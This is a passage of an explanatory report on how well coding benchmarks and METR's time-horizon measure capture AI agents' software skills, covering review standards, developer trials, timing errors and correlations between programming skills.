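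The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code when the request mentions it in only one place. An agent can often do this by searching carefully, without prior knowledge of the project. Reference solutions also change 89% more lines than before, so longer tasks may explain part of the drop in scores.

FrontierCode's standard may be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found faults in the original. Cognition publishes no human baseline, so we don't know how a skilled newcomer would score. It also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents the kind of independent audit that found many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

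### A correct change that fails review

One FrontierCode task shows how a change can work perfectly and still be unacceptable. A C++ project wants all its warnings to go through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. Some warnings have several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled them like this, in simplified form:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
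```

The first line uses the new function, and the second writes directly to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output can't distinguish them. But if the project later made `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, the first version would put half the message in the file and half on the screen. Lu and colleagues report that this mistake fails a blocker, so the whole change scores zero.

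The guidelines given to the model don't mention multi-line messages. But the request was to "encapsulate" the warnings, and programmers usually do that to keep the decision about where warnings go in one place, so a careful C++ programmer who had never seen the project could work out what the maintainer wanted. The failure is better evidence of weak design judgement than of missing knowledge about this codebase.

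A score of zero also exaggerates how far the change was from being usable. A real maintainer would probably leave a comment, and the agent could fix the problem in a minute. METR's reviewers also rated how close each change was to being ready. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes but rated them about 90% ready on average.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

If familiarity with a codebase saves as much time as METR's contractor comparison suggests, AI tools that lack it should help a project's experienced developers less than they help newcomers. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

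The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. This is another reason to be cautious about self-reports, since people can misjudge even the effect of a tool they have just used.

METR thought the developers' familiarity with their projects probably contributed to the slowdown. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and the tools lacked knowledge that the developers took for granted. But METR did not vary familiarity experimentally, and other explanations are possible, such as the time developers spent checking and correcting unreliable output.

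METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest a material speed-up, but that this trial design has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If the developer leaves out those four, the trial will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

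Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and all three finish, the time per task could be an hour or 20 minutes, depending on how one counts. The trial is evidence that newer AI tools save experienced developers time, but it can't reliably establish how much. It also doesn't show that the agents have learned the projects, because a developer who knows a project well may supply the missing knowledge by pointing an agent to the right file and rejecting changes that don't fit.

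### Whether notes can replace experience

One reply to Naur is that agents can get this knowledge from documentation, long inputs and stored notes. A person may forget a design document read last year, but an agent can reread it before every change. It can also search old bug reports and review discussions, which often record why a project does things a certain way. Naur's second group of compiler programmers probably had much less such material.

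The reply is convincing for some of what maintainers know. Kwa and colleagues describe a maintainer who uses memories of past bugs to guess the cause of a new one, familiarity with the code to find it, and knowledge of the organisation's priorities to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. An agent can look up past bugs, and fast searching can partly make up for unfamiliarity with the code. The agent can learn the priorities only if somebody has recorded them or can answer its questions.

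Projects can also turn some of this knowledge into automatic checks. Gorinova and colleagues propose that a coding system learn from recurring criticism in reviews. In their own system, an agent maintains some of the rules that later changes must satisfy. This would work well for `LOG_WARNING`, since a simple rule could forbid warnings that bypass the function. It would work less well for a judgement such as whether a new feature deserves its own module. Gorinova and colleagues regard specifying such requirements as the central open problem in evaluating coding agents.

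Naur's compiler story suggests that good documentation isn't enough. The second group had documentation about the facilities they bypassed but didn't see how it applied to their problem. An agent could fail in the same way, or it might not consult its notes at all. Kwa and colleagues saw agents guess how to use an interface and open the document describing it only after an error, even though their instructions mentioned the document. That was in early 2025, and newer agents may be more careful.

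Acceptance rates in real projects don't settle the question either. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 changes written by agents, in which projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them. The agents could use any notes the projects had, but a project may decline a change because it no longer wants the feature or has already accepted another solution.

A better test would give the same agent the same tasks with the code alone, with the project's documentation, and with notes from a year of earlier reviews. Maintainers would judge the results without knowing which materials the agent had. If the notes brought the agent's acceptance rate close to that of experienced contributors, Naur's claim that the theory can't be passed on in writing would matter little in practice. If they mostly prevented exact repeats of old mistakes, Naur would be right about the more valuable part of what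 maintainers know.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

The `LOG_WARNING` rule followed from good design, but other conventions are impossible to work out from general principles. Suppose a company asks an agent to let staff remove duplicate invoices from its invoicing software. The agent adds a button that deletes them, and every test passes. But the company never deletes an invoice, because its accountant needs an unbroken series of invoice numbers. Everyone there knows to mark unwanted invoices as cancelled instead, but nobody has written this down.

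The code may contain clues to the rule. If each invoice has a field called `cancelled`, and nothing else in the program deletes invoices, a thoughtful newcomer would at least ask whether "remove" means delete. An agent that asked the same question would show good judgement without knowing the rule. If there are no such clues, even an excellent programmer could make the mistake. If a benchmark counted that mistake as a failure when the agent had nobody to ask, the result would depend on luck.

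An evaluator could distinguish these possibilities by letting the agent ask questions, giving it one round of review, and later setting another task to which the same rule applies, such as clearing out old test invoices. The first attempt would test whether the agent notices the clues, the revision whether it can use a correction, and the later task whether it has kept what it learned, in its notes or elsewhere. A new employee might well delete an invoice in the first week, but colleagues would expect them not to do it again.

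## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, but it may need only 20 minutes for each, since agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two hours describe how hard the tasks are, assuming that work that takes people longer is also harder for models.

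### From timings to a horizon

METR records how long people take on each task, runs a model on the same task several times, and marks each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

```text
p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Here `p` is the model's chance of success on a task, `t` is the time the task takes a person, `h` is the model's time horizon, and `β` sets how steeply `p` falls as tasks get longer. A program searches for the values of `h` and `β` that make the model's record of successes and failures most likely. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to `p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)`.

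Suppose the search gives a horizon of two hours and a `β` of 1:

| Human time for the task | `t/h` | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1/4 | 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is `h × (1/4)^(1/β)`. If `β` were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would drop to seven and a half minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay at two hours. The models in the 2025 paper had 50% horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a ratio of about ten.

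The logarithm makes every doubling of human time an equal step in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. This choice is convenient, but nothing known about how models work requires it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used mathematical programming puzzles to compare METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The models ranked almost identically under both curves, and their horizons were of the same order of magnitude. The study treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark and one group of people, not as fixed properties of a model.

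### The people who set the scale

METR used 170 tasks in its 2025 paper, and the version from January 2026 has 228. Sixty-six of these take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. METR's staff did them, because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every timing. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. For these, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

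The contractors generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. The contractors lacked the project knowledge that made maintainers much faster on METR's own code, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

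When several people complete a task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that ordinary averages would make the recorded times about 25% longer.

For five tasks from RE-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark, people instead had eight hours to get the best score they could. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for about that long. The eight hours were a time limit, so nobody knows how quickly a person could have reached the same score. People could also use AI tools, which may have raised the score a model has to match.

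Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seem to have been bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also rewarded contractors who guessed quickly or gave up early, because they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

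Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, the recorded time is three hours, although a typical person would probably need longer. This bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the contractors, whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task, they got a time horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because of the pay scheme, and advise against comparing it directly with a model's horizon.

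### Tasks longer than a working day

Human timings are scarcest for long tasks, where METR needs them most to measure the best models. In the January 2026 version, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a task has no usable timing, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help, from evidence such as the length of similar tasks or the time a staff member spent checking that the task worked.

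By early 2026 the suite was also running out of tasks that the best model couldn't do. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Too few tasks were beyond the model to estimate its time horizon precisely. The estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours from this suite are unreliable.

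In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale. According to Newsroom America, they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long. Timing four people on a single 160-hour task would take 640 hours, about a quarter of the 2,529 hours spent on all the timed attempts in the 2025 paper.

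Even a perfectly accurate human time might be a weaker measure of difficulty for month-long tasks. Cotra points out that one person usually has to do an hour of debugging alone, because each step depends on the one before. In a month-long project, such as building an online shop, several people can work on the checkout and the stock system at the same time. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. If most month-long projects are bundles of shorter ones, their length in human hours measures the amount of work more than its difficulty.

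A bundle is still harder to finish than any one of its parts. If a project consists of 20 independent jobs and a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95^20), unless someone checks the work and has it redone. Cotra also doubts that projects divide so cleanly, because people work better when they understand the whole, and planning how to split a six-month project might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need.

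### What an hour of work contains

Human time predicts models' results well across the full range of task lengths, from seconds to many hours. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Prediction is easier over a range this wide, which runs from choosing a file (three seconds) to speeding up a program with specialised code for graphics chips (eight hours).

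Comparing tasks of similar length is a stricter test of human working time as a measure of difficulty, because an hour of work can include reading, typing, looking things up, waiting and having an idea. Models save more time on some of these than on others. METR attributes the models' speed partly to taking fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

METR would place two tasks that each take an engineer an hour at the same point on its scale, even if the work is very different. One task might be converting 40 settings files to a new format, which is simple but takes a lot of typing. In the other, the engineer might spend 50 minutes trying to explain a wrong result, realise that two parts of the program round numbers differently, and fix it in ten. A model can do the typing in a minute or two, but its speed helps much less with the second task if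 it doesn't identify the rounding as the cause.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up a particular network connection. Much of a short task's recorded length may therefore come from work that hardly slows a model down.

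METR's results for GPT-5 show how much difficulty can vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve gives it roughly even odds on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5^6), compared with the roughly two thirds observed.

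A 50% success rate is therefore mainly an average over tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it can't. Retrying helps only with tasks that the model sometimes solves, and users can't identify those tasks from how long they take a human.

Some of the difference has known causes. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for 16 features that make work "messier", such as limited resources or an environment that changes on its own. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

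The link between human time and difficulty can be very different in other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial puzzles as an example of tasks that are quick for people but hard for models, and notes that other tasks take people extremely long but models very little time. Even within programming, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance jobs and a model's success rate. Kwa expected price to reflect engineers' hours reasonably well and could not explain the result.

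### Estimating difficulty from models' results

Researchers can check how well human time measures difficulty by estimating difficulty without it. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods, common in educational testing, that estimate test-takers' ability and task difficulty together from successes and failures. In a simple version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

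```text
p = σ(ability − difficulty)
```

Item response theory finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the full table of results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. If nearly every model fails a 20-minute task and nearly every model solves a two-hour task, item response theory rates the 20-minute task as harder because more models failed it, while METR's formula rates the two-hour task as harder because people took longer.

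*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) combines the two approaches, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It divides each task's difficulty into a part predicted by human time, a part shared with similar tasks, and a part specific to that task. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replace the line with a spline, a flexible curve whose slope can vary, and require only that it never go down.

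Their curve was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that took people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that took 3 minutes. Individual tasks in this range still varied in difficulty, but human times barely predicted which were hard. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

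The overhead that Kwa and colleagues saw in their recordings may explain part of the flat stretch. Two tasks can both take 10 minutes even if one requires two minutes of programming and the other eight, with reading taking up the rest. Nguyen and Fithian did not test this explanation, and it fits tasks at the shorter end of the range better than those of 20 or 30 minutes.

To check whether the flexible curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the groups of similar tasks and predicted results on the rest. It did better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly ones from around the time of GPT-4, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. The two methods gave almost the same curves for the strongest models, so the finding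 changes estimates of progress in the GPT-4 period more than it changes the latest horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores and found them nearly identical to METR's published horizons, even though their own time horizons differed from METR's for some models. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of how far apart models are in ability, even where the horizons in minutes are wrong.

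Their method assumes that the tasks represent real work and that a single number can describe a model's ability. The longest tasks take 30 hours, and the researchers see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond that. The curve could flatten again between a week and a month, and nobody would know until there were enough tasks of that length.

### Errors in the timings

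Even where human time is a good guide to difficulty, METR may have measured it inaccurately. Barry estimated the measurement error in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026, by comparing different people's times on the same task and by comparing researchers' initial guesses of a task's length with later timings.

About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. For a task that really takes two hours, a single timing will usually fall between 40 minutes and 6 hours, and an estimate between 30 minutes and 8 hours. By Barry's figures, the combined time from four people would usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

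Random errors in the recorded times don't cancel out at the top of the scale. A task can appear among the longest because it is long or because someone overestimated it, so the longest recorded times tend to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate by how much, Barry added extra random error to the recorded times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extended the pattern backwards to the case of no error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% for the leading models.

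Because of the shape of METR's curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks force the curve to slope gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could stay high for short tasks and then drop more steeply.

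A handful of tasks can also have a large effect on a model's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out those tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the model was good at that kind of optimisation work. Leaving out the public tasks changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%.

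ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in November and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. This could offset much of the reduction Barry estimated for noise, but the two analyses used different methods, so we can't simply add their results.

ErnestScribbler also considered whether METR's people were unusually fast or slow as a group. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a four-hour horizon could be anything from about 1 hour 45 minutes to about 9 hours. Including the uncertainty about human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because they were already wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49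 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Why the growth rate is more reliable

Defenders of the time horizon accept most of these criticisms but argue that the main result is the growth trend, not the exact horizon of a particular model. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. ErnestScribbler found that such doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, including those that changed the horizons substantially.

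If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, all the horizons would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. A series of one, two and four hours would become two, four and eight.

Even an error that affects only the newest models has little effect on the average doubling time over a long enough period. The 2025 paper gave GPT-2, from 2019, a horizon of two seconds and o3, from 2025, a horizon of 110 minutes. This is about a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings. If o3's true horizon were only 55 minutes, the increase would still be nearly 11 doublings, and the average doubling time would be about 9% longer.

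This long range, from one second to 30 hours, is one of the measure's main advantages because it lets METR place GPT-2 and o3 on one scale. A benchmark with a fixed set of similar tasks can't usefully compare the two, because GPT-2 would fail nearly everything or o3 would solve nearly everything. The measure's unit, human working time, is also easy to understand. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks, covers more kinds of work, but its scores have no meaning outside the index. Kwa acknowledged in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that METR chose the time horizon because people could interpret it, even though it uses data inefficiently. METR then made as few tasks as it could, because good ones are very expensive.

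Growth over a short period is less certain. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks recorded as eight hours really take people four, there have been only two doublings, one every six months. According to Kwa, a colleague, Tom Cunningham, warned that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 in this way, because most of its longer tasks have no timings.

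ErnestScribbler raised a related possible bias that can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. This would compress the top of the scale, and horizons would have grown faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

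## Skill profiles and what one score says about other skills

A time horizon summarizes a model's ability in one number. Employers do something similar when they use a one-hour coding exercise to choose applicants for work it hardly covers, such as reading old code and finding bugs. The exercise is useful to the extent that people who do well on it also do well at that work.

People who are good at one programming skill are usually good at others, because years of programming give them practice in all these skills at once. A model's developers can train it heavily on one kind of task and hardly at all on another, so its skill profile (how strong it is at each skill) could be much less even.

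### Tracing, explaining and writing code

In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) measured how tracing, explaining and writing code were related, using the final exams of 38 consenting students in a first Java course. Tracing questions asked students to work out by hand what code would return, such as a loop that adds up the whole numbers to a given limit. Explaining questions asked them to say in plain English what code was for, and a line-by-line description earned few marks. Writing questions asked for new code, including a method that builds a name from a pet's name and parts of two other names.

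| Skill | Correlation with writing code | Share of the variation in writing it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, all questions | 0.56 | 32% |
| Tracing loops only | 0.63 | 39% |
| Explaining | 0.56 | 31% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that they have no such link. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 means that a student in the top half for tracing has about a 69% chance of being in the top half for writing. An employer with nothing else to go on would find the tracing score useful, but relying on it would mean being wrong about nearly one in three of these students.

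The last column is the correlation squared. Loop tracing and explaining together account for 46% of the variation in writing scores, less than the 70% their separate figures (39% and 31%) add up to. The 24-point difference is variation that either skill can predict, so the two sets of questions partly measure the same thing.

Before calculating these correlations, Lopez and colleagues removed the part of each score that an essay question in the same exam could predict. The correlations therefore don't just reflect good students doing well at everything, although one essay is a crude measure of general ability. With only 38 students, the true value behind a correlation of 0.56 could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.75.

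Scores on tracing code without loops had a correlation of 0.30 with scores on writing code, which was too weak to be significant by the researchers' standard. They suspect that these tracing questions were too easy. A test that most people pass can't separate good performers from very good ones. Benchmarks such as CRUXEval have the same problem, because leading models score close to the maximum.

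Lopez and colleagues had suggested that the skills form a ladder, with tracing and explaining below writing. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with more than 600 students in a Python course, in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*. For each of the course's four exams, they ranked 151 possible arrangements of four skills that ended in writing. A simplified version of the original ladder came 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th.

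The ladder did badly partly because all the skills correlated very highly, so the data couldn't show which were prerequisites for others. Teachers can't use these data to decide what to teach first, but the strong correlations are useful for predicting one skill from another, in either direction.

### Good programmers who debug badly

Debugging fits the pattern less well. In a 2005 study of compiler errors and debugging, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues found that many students who understood programming well could not debug effectively. According to *A Think-Aloud Study of Novice Debugging*, these students did not understand the structure of the program they were debugging. The students blamed their difficulty on someone else having written it.

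The relationship is lopsided. Michaeli and Romeike (2019), in *Current Status and Perspectives of Debugging in the K12 Classroom*, review this and similar studies and conclude that good debuggers are typically good programmers, but that good programmers are not necessarily good debuggers. Invented figures for 100 students show how both can be true:

| | Good debuggers | Weak debuggers |
|---|---|---|
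| Good programmers | 20 | 30 |
| Weak programmers | 5 | 45 |

Among these students, 80% of the good debuggers are good programmers, but only 40% of the good programmers are good debuggers. The correlation between the two skills is about 0.35. Only 25% of all the students debug well, so an employer who tests only programming would still find more good debuggers than one who picks at random, but most of the people hired would be weak debuggers. An employer would learn much more about programming from a debugging test than about debugging from a programming test.

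Most of this evidence comes from beginners. Students in the same course have had the same few months to practise each skill, so their results are weak evidence about people whose careers have given them practice in different skills.

Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014) had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days, and used the results to build a test of programming skill. They scored the test with the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. The test met the usual technical standards, and its scores correlated with outside variables as theory predicted.

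This is good evidence that one scale can describe how professionals differ on short Java tasks, because the model wouldn't have fitted well if the tasks had ranked the developers in very different orders. But the developers had two working days for 19 tasks, or less than an hour each, so the test could hardly include what a maintainer learns about a project over five years. Even an excellent score would therefore be poor evidence that anyone has that knowledge.

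### One general factor across models

A general factor is a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores on many different tests. Language models appear to have one. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared dozens of open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data is consistent with this. They gave each model one ability score and came close to reproducing METR's published horizons.

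The strong general factor comes partly from the range of models tested. If a collection runs from small, old models to large, new ones, almost any set of tests will show one, because the newest models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, arithmetic and bridge design would be highly correlated in a group containing both schoolchildren and engineers. Buyers usually choose among a few leading models of similar strength, and the general factor may explain much less about how those differ.

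The tests may also overlap in what they require. To investigate this, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recalling details from a passage, and wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They used the questions to find the roughly 1% of a model's parameters (the numbers set by training) that mattered most for an ability, looking only at one type of layer. Then they set those parameters to zero and ran the damaged model on ten standard benchmarks.

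Their measure is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

```text
impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)
```

If a model solves 60% of a set of coding tasks before the damage and 45% afterwards, and guessing would solve none, the impact is the 15-point drop divided by 60, or 0.25. Kim and colleagues found that most benchmarks drew on several abilities, and that the two coding benchmarks drew on the broadest mixture. Benchmarks with similar labels could draw on quite different mixtures.

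If coding tests depend on many of the same abilities, models' scores on them should rise together. But deleting parameters is a rough method, because it can harm abilities other than the intended one. The models were also small, and the coding tasks were short, self-contained Python functions. A task that takes a week in a large project may depend on things outside the ten abilities.

### Coding scores against debugging scores

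For coding evaluations, the narrower question is whether a model that writes code well also debugs well. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Majdoub and Ben Charrada, 2024) compared five open models on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short functions, and DebugBench, the collection of LeetCode programs with planted bugs.

| Model | Writing (HumanEval) | Debugging (DebugBench) |
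|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 70B | 67.8% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 79.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 58.6% |

The correlation between coding and debugging scores is 0.20, but it rises to 0.99 without DeepSeek-Coder, which was second from last at writing code and easily the best at debugging. Majdoub and Ben Charrada see a hint that models that write code better also debug better, but no definite connection, and five models are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

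The example still shows how a correlation can mislead a buyer. A buyer who had tested only the other four models would have been sure the writing score was enough and rejected the best debugger of the five.

These models are long obsolete, but similar surprises have occurred since. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had level scores on CRUXEval, but their scores diverged when the functions were given new inputs. Four leading models of 2026 had similar scores on one version of FrontierCode and very different scores on the next.

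All of this is compatible with a general factor. If one dimension explains 80% of the variation across tests, the other 20% is enough for a model to be unusually good or bad at one thing. The general factor is a reasonable guide to which of two models is better overall when one is far ahead, but a poor guide to whether a particular model can do a job it hasn't been tested on.

### Explaining a solution, writing it and testing it

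Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, looked for unevenness within one kind of work. They took 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and gave models three jobs on each:

- Explain in words how to solve the problem. Another model, o3-mini, compared the explanation with the official one.
- Write a program that solves it and passes all the official tests.
- Invent test inputs that expose every wrong program that human contestants had submitted.

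Models that were better at explaining solutions also tended to be better at writing programs, and both scores fell as the problems got harder. Explanations scored higher than programs, typically by up to 20 points, so models sometimes described a correct method and then failed to carry it out.

Scores for inventing tests, by contrast, dipped on problems of medium difficulty and recovered on the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues think medium problems have more special cases that are easy to overlook, while the hardest ones mainly require a clever method. Giving a model the official explanation helped it write the program but didn't significantly improve its tests. A correct program did improve them.

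This suggests that knowing how to solve a problem and knowing how a solution might go wrong are partly separate skills. The main evidence is how scores change with the difficulty of the problem, which is less direct than a correlation across models would be. The grading also differs. A set of tests fails if it misses even one wrong submission, so the score depends on how many subtle mistakes people happened to make. The models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, are also well behind those of late 2026.

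Zhang and colleagues also compared mistakes by recording which tests each wrong program passed and failed. Their similarity measure is the share of tests on which two programs have the same result, minus the share on which they differ, so two programs that agree on nine tests out of ten score 0.8. Most pairs of wrong programs written by models scored above 0.8, while those written by people were much more varied.

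Two programs can have a high similarity score without sharing a mistake. If each passes 19 of 20 tests and fails a different one, they agree on 18 tests and differ on two, which gives a similarity of 0.8. But Zhang and colleagues also counted distinct patterns of passes and failures, and people's programs again showed more variety than the models' did. Combining several models produced more variety than using one, but less than people's programs showed.

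### Models that improve together and stay uneven

If models tend to fail in the same places, a correlation across models won't reveal it. A correlation describes how models differ from one another, and a weakness they all share makes no difference between them. Suppose three models had these invented scores:

| Model | Repairing bugs that a report describes | Diagnosing faults that nobody has described |
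|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 15% |

The correlation is 1, and one general factor explains every difference in the table. Yet every model solves less than a fifth as many diagnosis tasks as repair tasks.

The table doesn't prove that the models are uneven either, because the diagnosis test might be harder than the repair test. If experienced engineers also scored 80% and 15%, model C would have the same profile as an engineer. If they scored 80% and 75%, model C would match them at repair and be far behind at diagnosis. The models' scores are the same in both cases, so we need human results to know which case is true.

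A correlation across models does support predictions about new models trained in much the same way. If a fourth such model scored 70% on repairs, 12 or 13% would be a sensible guess for its diagnosis score. The guess would fail if developers had trained the model specifically for repair tasks, as JetBrains found when it tested models tuned for SWE-bench on other kinds of Django work.

The correlation doesn't show that a model that repairs bugs as well as a good engineer also diagnoses faults as well as one. That inference assumes that repair and diagnosis are related in models the same way they are in people. Even with a correlation of 1 among models, they could be much better or worse at diagnosis than people with the same repair skill.

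### What nine benchmarks claim to measure

Berndt and colleagues checked how clearly current benchmarks define the ability they test. They collected the nine coding benchmarks in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appeared in all three, so the companies' own comparisons mostly use different tests.

One of the researchers read the original publications for nine benchmarks, with help from a language model, and looked for a statement of the ability each benchmark was meant to measure. Only the publications for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual included one. For six others, the researcher had to infer the ability from the tasks. The blog post that introduced FrontierSWE had too little information to infer it.

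| Benchmark | Tasks | Intended ability |
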